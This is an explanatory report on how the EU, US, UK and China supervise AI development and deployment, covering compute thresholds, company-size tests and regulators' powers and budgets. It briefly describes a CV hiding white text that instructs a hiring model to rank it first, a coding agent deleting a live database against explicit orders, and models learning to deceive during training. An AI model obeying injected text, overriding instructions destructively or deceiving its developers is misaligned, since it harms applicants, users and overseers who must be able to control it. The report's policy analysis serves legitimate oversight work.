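# Supervising AI research, production and deployment to protect people

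## What does it mean to supervise AI, and what is it meant to protect people from?

Supervision of artificial intelligence (AI) is continuing oversight of the organisations that build and use it. The supervisor, usually a public authority, can demand information, judge conduct and require changes. Banks, airlines and drug makers have worked under supervision for decades, and governments began to extend it to AI in the early 2020s. Supervision can begin at any of three stages: research, when a team explores what a model can do; production, when a company turns the model into a product and releases it; and use, when people put the product to work. Lawyers distinguish the developer, which builds a model or system and makes it available, from the deployer, which uses a system in its own work, though one company can be both.

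Peter Wills, who has written about supervision for the research organisation GovAI, treats it as a distinct way of governing. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as giving government staff the power to gather information and wide discretion over what to do with it. This discretion separates supervision from one-off rule-making. A parliament might forbid discriminatory hiring software with one rule for everybody, while a supervisor could ask one company for its test results, conclude that the tests covered too few applicants, and order more. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests that supervision might be the best way to reduce risk without stifling innovation among developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. But he acknowledges that supervisors hold real power and sometimes answer to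 few people for how they use it.

Under liability law, a court orders compensation after somebody has suffered harm, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make companies careful. This only works if victims know what happened to them and can prove it. The European Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, for example in hiring. An applicant who never learns that software ranked the applications has no evidence to take to court. A supervisor can examine ten thousand applications together and find patterns that no single applicant could see.

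A company's own managers can see more than any court or authority because they have the model, the data and the engineers. But they can also overrule their safety staff when a rival is about to release something. Supervision adds a check by people whose salaries don't depend on the launch. It doesn't replace internal management, and much of a supervisor's work is reviewing the company's own checks.

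Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that periodic inspections and standard reports cannot keep up with a complex, fast-moving, high-stakes industry. Bennett wants officials with extensive access who follow one company continuously and come to know it well. They could have a desk inside the company, but Bennett considers this optional, although people tend to picture the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. By this standard, most AI law now in force provides rather thin supervision, as a hypothetical product shows.

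### A hiring assistant, from research to use

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and recommends whom to interview.

In the research stage, engineers train a model on ten years of a client's hiring decisions. If the client favoured men, the model learns to favour men. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not fix this, because sports clubs, schools and career breaks can also indicate sex. The public learned of one such case from journalists in 2018, when Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting model after its staff found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

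The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would let a supervisor see little of this stage. Its text, archived as *EU AI Act* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. Data protection law still applies, so an authority could at least ask where the CVs came from.

In production, the company adds an interface, a cut-off score and instructions, which introduce new faults. The ranking may be accurate on average but poor for applicants with disabilities, or an applicant may hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first. The Act lists recruitment as a sensitive use, so the assistant is a high-risk system. Its developer must manage risks throughout the product's life, examine the training data for bias, test the system against measures fixed in advance, build in automatic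 logs and let a human override the output.

Before selling the assistant, the developer must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the legal requirements. For hiring software, the developer does this alone. It verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside examiner. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, repeats this point. An authority can demand the developer's documents, but the developer does not need its approval before the first sale.

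Once an employer starts using the assistant, problems may come from the people using it, such as recruiters in a hurry who accept its ranking without reading the applications. The employer, as the deployer, must therefore assign oversight to someone competent, keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is in use. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authority. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot into a CV-ranker also takes on the developer's duties. A supervisor can see most at this stage, through logs, complaints and incident reports, and can have the product withdrawn, but by then some applicants have lost their chance at a job. None of these duties for high-risk systems applies until 2 December 2027.

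### The harms

The risk with the hiring assistant is that it leads to unfair decisions about individuals. In the best-known real case, the Dutch tax authority chose which childcare-benefit claims to inspect using a risk-scoring model that counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. As is typical in such cases, the model was only one part of a harsh system, which makes blame hard to assign.

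Unsafe products injure people directly. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

Misuse requires a person with bad intent and a tool that makes the act easy. In 2024 a Spanish juvenile court sentenced fifteen minors to a year's probation for spreading AI-generated nude images of girls at their schools in Almendralejo. The European Union has since banned apps that produce such images.

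Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In a small case in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data. The more serious worry is that much more capable systems could take actions nobody could reverse. This harm could begin inside the developer's company before the system is released, so a law that applies only once a system is sold is much less suited to preventing it than to regulating hiring software.

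### The tools

| Tool | What happens | Usual moment |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | A committee decides whether a research project may go ahead, and on what conditions | Before research |
| Notification | A developer informs an authority about a model or product, without needing its consent | Before or at release |
| Licence | An authority grants permission, without which the activity is unlawful, and can withdraw it | Before training, release or use |
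| Conformity assessment | The maker or an outside body checks a product against legal requirements | Before sale |
| Audit | Independent examiners check whether a company meets a standard or keeps its own commitments | Any stage |
| Monitoring | Developers, deployers or authorities collect evidence of how a product behaves | After release |
| Sanctions | An authority or court fines a company, orders a correction or removes a product from the market | After a breach |

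A check before release can prevent irreversible harm, but the examiner has to predict how strangers will use the product. A check after release can draw on evidence of actual use, but by then someone may already have been harmed. The hiring assistant's harm can be only partly undone. An authority can make the developer correct the ranking, but few of the rejected applicants will ever get the job they applied for. Early checks are easiest to justify where the harm would be severe and permanent. If a product's faults are easy to reverse, a long wait for approval may do people more harm than good.

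Breaking a binding rule carries a penalty. Voluntary commitments are quicker to write and revise, but a company can drop them when they become expensive. In practice the two overlap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it meets its binding duties. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, can send a company a "simple request" for information. The company may decline to answer, but a misleading answer can bring a fine. If the AI Office makes the same request by formal decision, the company must reply.

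### Three approaches

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, by the European Commission's count, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The next tier, high-risk systems, covers listed uses such as hiring, credit, education, policing and border control, as well as AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. The third tier has transparency rules, under which people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. All other systems, including spam filters and most AI now in use, face no new rules. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, have separate rules on transparency and copyright. Their developers must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks if the model is capable or widespread enough, which the Act presumes of models trained with more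 than a certain amount of compute.

The United States has no general federal law on AI. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so an outside examiner would check the imagined assistant there but not in Paris. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Federal agencies apply older statutes on medical devices, cars or discrimination where they fit. For frontier models, the federal government relies on promises from the companies, most recently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Americans' protection therefore depends a good deal on where they live and the industry involved.

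Since August 2023, China has required companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they offer the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion. An ethics committee must also approve some sensitive research. The rules cover discrimination and privacy, and they also require output to uphold "core socialist values". The same review therefore protects both users and the government's control of speech, and outsiders can rarely tell which purpose decided a case.

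### The EU timetable and why it slipped

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several start dates. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; the duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
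| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including openness towards users; the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
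| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union delayed the Act's requirements by sixteen months for the listed uses and by a year for the products. It explained the delay by saying that technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements, and that compliance would cost more than expected. According to the law firm Cooley, both industry and member states had complained about the pace. Their complaint had some merit, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard neither the developer of a hiring tool nor the official who inspects it can say with much confidence what that is. But the delay also gives employers sixteen more months to use such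 tools without the Act's safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' assurance that the changes do not lower the level of protection.

Some products will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties would start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and further copies of the same model share the exemption. So a company that releases its hiring assistant in November 2027 has an advantage over one that releases in December. Because software changes often, the exemption may be short, depending on how strictly authorities interpret "significant".

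The amending regulation loosened some rules and tightened others. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists simpler paperwork for companies with fewer than 750 staff, a narrower definition of "safety component", and the transfer of machinery to its own sector's rules. The new ban covers purpose-built "nudifier" apps and any other system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The AI Office also became the sole supervisor of most systems built by the developer of their underlying general-purpose model, with powers to enter premises, examine records and impose fines. The hiring company would answer to the AI Office if it trained its own general-purpose model, or to a national authority if it rents one from another company.

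### What makes supervision scientific

Supervision is scientific to the extent that its decisions rest on tests, measured risk and review by experts who have no stake in the result. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, repeats this definition in *Risk levels*.

The hiring assistant could be tested by giving it 5,000 applications from women and 5,000 from men with comparable qualifications, and counting how many it recommends from each group. If it recommends 30% of the men and 21% of the women, the ratio is 0.70. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The gap of nine percentage points is about ten times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only twenty applicants of each sex, a gap of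 six recommended men to four women could easily be due to chance. A single small employer may therefore be unable to detect the bias in its own software, while a supervisor who can combine many employers' logs will find it easily. Experts then check whether the qualifications really were comparable, and whether the developer chose the measure before seeing the results.

The legal scholar Ebers (2024) criticises the AI Act for its limited reliance on empirical evidence, its closed list of risk categories and its lack of a risk-benefit analysis. The Act's text supports the criticism of the list. The Commission may add high-risk uses in light of documented harm, but only within eight areas that lawmakers fixed in 2024, so adding a use outside those areas would require new legislation, even if its dangers were well measured. The criticism about benefits goes a little too far, because the Commission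 must consider a system's likely benefits when deciding whether to add a use.

Measurement also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. The Act requires that the risk left after all precautions be "acceptable", and the developer makes that judgement first. A test can establish the nine-point gap and how certain it is, but how large a gap an employer may tolerate is a question about fairness. A supervisor who presents the answer as a scientific finding hides the part of the decision that the public has most reason to argue about.

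## Which AI models, companies and uses should be supervised?

No authority can examine all software that uses AI, so legislators have to decide what to supervise. They have chosen particular uses, such as hiring; models, usually those that took a great deal of computation to train; and companies, based on their revenue or spending. This choice largely determines whether the hiring assistant is supervised. An EU supervisor can oversee it because it is used for hiring, however small its developer. California's law on frontier models would not cover it, because its developer earns too little and its model took too little computing power to train.

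### Drawing the line by use

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers critical infrastructure, public benefits, the courts and elections, as well as hiring and credit. The case for such a list is that the same technology can be harmless in one setting and ruinous in another. A model that ranks holiday photographs needs no supervision, but a similar model could keep people out of work if employers used it to rank job applicants. The model's size matters little here. The risk-scoring model in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal was tiny by today's standards, and no threshold based on computing power would have covered it.

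Some of the list's boundaries look arbitrary. It treats software that sets premiums for life or health insurance as high-risk, but not software that prices car insurance. The Act also exempts products in listed areas that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The developer makes the first judgment about whether its product qualifies. Products that profile people cannot be exempted, which should rule out the hiring assistant.

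Critics also complain that use-based laws apply too broadly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI with a material effect on access to jobs, loans and other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a court might have rejected such a literal reading, but a small employer would not want to go to court to find out.

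Their objection about frontier models is harder to answer. A model may learn to deceive people during training, before it has any use, and the customer who later deploys it has little chance of noticing. Legislators also cannot list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. A list of supervised uses therefore suits harms that people already understand, such as unfair hiring, but protects poorly against loss of control.

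### Drawing the line by model

Most laws on frontier models start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training, and officials can apply it without first agreeing which capabilities are dangerous. For years it was also a fair guide, since models trained with more compute were generally more capable. The usual American threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, no research had found that models become especially dangerous at that level. Supporters of an early California bill, SB 1047, chose the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

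| Law or bill | Training compute, in operations | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: basic duties for general-purpose models | 10^23 | No test |
| EU AI Act: duties on systemic risk | 10^25, or designation below that | No test |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million in the preceding year |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue of $500 million in the preceding year |
| Michigan's HB 4668 (bill) | No test | Over $5 million of compute on the model, and over $100 million on models in the preceding 12 months |
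| FRONTIER Act (federal bill): any frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act: "large" developer | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act: "very large" developer | Over 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |

The American compute thresholds are ten times higher than the European one, so far fewer models meet them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) exceeded 10^26 operations. Around fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply but the American compute tests are not met.

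*Regulating the Frontier*, from the Washington think tank AEI, groups California and New York with Illinois, which has enacted a similar law. Illinois's SB 315 differs mainly in requiring evaluation by outsiders, which California and New York both considered and dropped, according to CSIS.

Counting the operations used to train a model is hard because it's unclear which ones to include. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute used to write that text should count. They ask the same about training runs that crash and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. If two states answered differently, the same model could fall under the law in one but not the other. A company near the threshold would also have a reason to choose a counting method that kept it below.

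Compute used after training also makes it harder to decide which models to supervise. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved when it had more time to work on a question, and the much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that month. Newsom wrote that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones.

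### How fast a compute threshold decays

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the models it was written for. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They estimated how much capability extra compute adds from three families of Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. They then calculated how much the best models had improved beyond what their extra compute explained.

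At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need a sixth as many, or about 1.7 × 10^25, in a year, and fewer than 10^25 after about 1.3 years (log 10 ÷ log 6). A model as capable as one just over the American threshold today could then be trained with too few operations to reach the European threshold.

The sixfold figure is quite uncertain. Estimates for the three Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and at fiftyfold the training compute needed for the same capability would fall below 10^25 FLOP in about seven months. Another method, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable, gives about ninefold a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they lacked the data to test in detail. Their scale averages many benchmarks, so the compute needed for a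 particular dangerous skill, such as helping someone to make a pathogen, could fall much faster or slower than the average.

More direct evidence suggests that 10^26 operations is already too high a threshold to define the frontier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high, so supervisors who rely on outside estimates may overestimate how much compute a model used.

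The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so a narrow definition of training does not account for it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the threshold. That affects whether a law covers the company, but the threshold could still miss highly capable models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill in the table, requires a transparency report for each frontier model a developer releases. It would require none for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model were the best in the world.

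Section 3(f) of the bill allows an official in the Commerce Department to "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted, taking account of advances in hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because more ordinary companies can then afford to cross it. Congress would apparently have to pass a new law to lower the threshold in response to better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at one review would need about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later.

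A one-way threshold like this protects small companies from a regulator that keeps extending its reach. The EU accepted that risk in exchange for flexibility. The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, and it can designate a model that used less compute but poses a systemic risk. California's legislators considered a compromise in a clause they later dropped from SB 53. The attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, and the legislature would have decided whether the law should cover them. Of the three approaches, the EU's would best handle an unexpected model like o1-mini, provided the AI Office notices it in time.

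### Testing for the danger itself

If compute is only a stand-in for capability, supervisors could test capability directly. A law might apply to any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon. This would cover small models that are dangerous and exempt large ones that are harmless. But the tests need a model that is at least partly trained, and a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem, which is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings it under supervision. That objection is persuasive as long as developers do most of the testing, but it would be much weaker if a supervisor could order tests of models that developers had declared harmless.

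One possible compromise is to use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. A lower loss means a stronger model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He was proposing voluntary pacing, but legislators could use the same measure. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations does not. However, as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

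### Drawing the line by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that legislators, instead of classifying models, supervise the few large companies that build the most advanced ones. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They think frontier AI is more like banking than drug making, because developers keep changing their models after release and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the pills do not change after they leave the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

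Supervising one model at a time would also miss some dangers. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might run dozens of small models together, each below a compute threshold, or use a model internally to trade on financial markets. Supervising the company would cover all of these dangers. It would also avoid the argument over when an updated model counts as new, since the company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running.

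One objection is that a company could split itself up so that no part spends enough to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of treating linked firms as one, and that with perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier, a sudden reorganisation would be hard to miss. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives adds up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies to prevent this. But it also counts spending on security and evaluation towards the thresholds, so a company moves closer to qualifying when it spends more on testing its models.

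The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. They expect the frontier companies to change more slowly than the technology. That is plausible, and a spending test should keep finding those companies for some time. But a falling compute requirement weakens a spending test much as it weakens a compute test. If today's most worrying capability needs a sixth as much compute next year, companies spending well below $1 billion will be able to afford it. A company test is therefore good at finding whoever is likely to produce the next unfamiliar danger, but it does little about a known danger once smaller companies can afford to produce it.

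American legislators have mostly combined the two approaches. SB 53 and the RAISE Act pair a compute threshold with a revenue test, and in the federal bill a developer's size matters only if it meets the compute threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer under the bill, let alone a "very large" one. Given what Anthropic has disclosed about its models, this case is no longer far-fetched. Covering developers that meet either test would close the gap, but it would also cover some companies whose models are unremarkable.

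### Who is left outside

These boundaries benefit small developers most, largely by design. A start-up has few lawyers to handle compliance, and a supervisor with few engineers makes better use of their time by focusing on the biggest risks. The federal bill increases a developer's duties with its size. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, have a yearly audit and report on the risks of using models internally. Only very large developers must hire a government-licensed verification organisation.

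However, revenue is an odd measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no product when it raised $2 billion in April 2025. Such a company could spend billions on a frontier model and never count as "large" under the bill, which requires a company to meet both a revenue test and a spending test. It would then not have to file regular reports on internal use, even though it used its models only internally. A test based on spending alone would cover it.

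Legislators also worry about cheap models, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 reportedly cost only $6 million, though the work leading up to it cost far more. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. New York dropped that provision, and CSIS suggests that legislators saw how easily another technique could produce a small, powerful model outside the definition. Michigan's bill instead uses a developer's total spending on models over a year, which avoids naming a technique that may soon be out of date.

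It is harder to decide which firms to supervise when they modify somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, such a firm takes on the duties of a general-purpose model's developer only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, and hardly any modification comes close. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that compute. The rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it also leaves out some of the people most likely to make a model dangerous, especially if they start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

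The American bill adds the compute of the original training to that of any later modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The wording is less clear when a different developer modifies the model. If the original compute counts towards the second developer's total, a student who slightly adjusts a model already above the threshold becomes a frontier developer. If it does not, a company can license a powerful model, improve it greatly and stay outside the law.

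A law may cover a company but not a particular incident involving it. OpenAI easily meets the revenue test in California's SB 53, and by Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4.5 meets the compute test. Yet Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. The company's size is very unlikely to be the reason. American frontier laws also define the harms they are meant to prevent, and these are severe. In SB 53 the threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, according to CSIS. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also count a serious cybersecurity breach or a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident, so a supervisor there can act on much smaller incidents.

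## Who supervises AI, and what do they need to do it?

A law that covers the right companies can achieve little if nobody is able to enforce it. European Union officials can order a developer to give them access to its model. The United States and Britain depend mainly on government testers who work with whatever companies agree to share. China's internet regulator can block a chatbot's release to the public.

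### The main bodies

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are insufficient, it can examine the model itself through an online connection or by reading the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

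A Scientific Panel of sixty outside experts advises the AI Office. According to the European Commission, most are academics, no country has more than three members, and they serve renewable terms of 24 months. If the panel considers a model dangerous, it can send the office a formal alert, which gives the office grounds to examine the model. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel together with an Advisory Forum, which has members from business, universities and civil society and, like the panel, cannot issue orders.

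National authorities supervise most other AI. They can inspect documentation and training data, ask for source code when tests don't settle a question, and take a product off the market. The Act requires each country to give them enough money and enough staff who understand AI, but a small country may struggle to find those staff.

In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests advanced models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before the administration recently gave it its current name. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified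 tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It has no power to demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. It is also the industry's main contact in government and must guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, so the organisation that tests American models also has to defend the companies that make them.

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News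 International, 2026) noted that Trump did not say at the launch what powers the force would have. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window, and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board meet by the end of January to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

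The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to hand over documents and take it to court for unfair or deceptive practices. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. If a developer advertised a safety audit that never took place, the FTC could treat that as deception. However, it has no general power to make a developer test a model before release.

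Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, tests frontier models and publishes much of what it learns. Like CAISI, it relies on companies' consent and cannot stop a release.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration can inspect an AI service, make the developer explain its training data and algorithms, and suspend the service. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecommunications businesses and oversees technical standards for the AI industry.

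| Body | Power over developers | Staff or money | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Information, access to models, changes, withdrawal, fines | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them on AI safety | The European Commission, which also promotes European AI |
| EU national authorities | Documents, data, withdrawal, fines | Differs by country | National governments, though the Act requires independent decisions |
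| CAISI (US) | None | $10 million a year from Congress | The Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | None at its launch | Led by officials with other full-time jobs | The president and the chief of staff |
| FTC (US) | Documents, lawsuits over unfair or deceptive practices | About 1,200 staff for the whole economy | A commission, two of whose members the president dismissed in 2025 |
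| AI Security Institute (UK) | None | Roughly $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | A government minister |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Filing before release, inspection, suspension | No comparable figure | The Communist Party |
| Industry ministry (China) | Telecoms licences, technical standards | No comparable figure | The central government |

### Legal power and access to models

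Legal power matters most when a company would rather refuse to cooperate. When companies are willing, voluntary arrangements can achieve a lot. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all gone through the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews. But when access is voluntary, the people who most need a model may have to wait for it. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, even though Mythos was notable for its hacking ability.

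The same model prompted a member of the European Parliament to ask whether the EU could enforce its own rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, replied that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Yet mandatory access does not guarantee a thorough check. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify the compute figures and test results that companies report.

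Governments can also pressure companies without a statute. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes how the Trump administration in June 2026 effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Such pressure is fast, which helps when a model is dangerous. But the company has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on test results or for political reasons. ARI wants a defined procedure for restricting a model, which seems a reasonable minimum.

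### Technical staff, secure facilities and steady funding

The regulator then needs staff who can understand what the company hands over. The AI Office employed more than 140 people in mid-2026, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Epoch AI estimated in May that about eighteen models had crossed the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. That is a little over two safety staff per model, and they also have to study new versions and incidents. They can read reports and ask good questions, but they could not repeat most of a developer's own tests.

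CAISI has a smaller budget. IFP estimates that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for 2026 would pay for 28 people but no computers. The centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years, so about a third of its yearly $15 million is temporary. IFP calculates that a minimal version of the centre needs $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration has asked needs $84 million. IFP is campaigning for a bigger budget, and its model applies one salary to everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. Still, the $84 million is close to what Britain already spends.

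Congress agrees that CAISI needs more money, but not on how much. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported on a bill that would establish the centre permanently in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. FedScoop reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire. If the bill passes, Congress must still appropriate the money separately.

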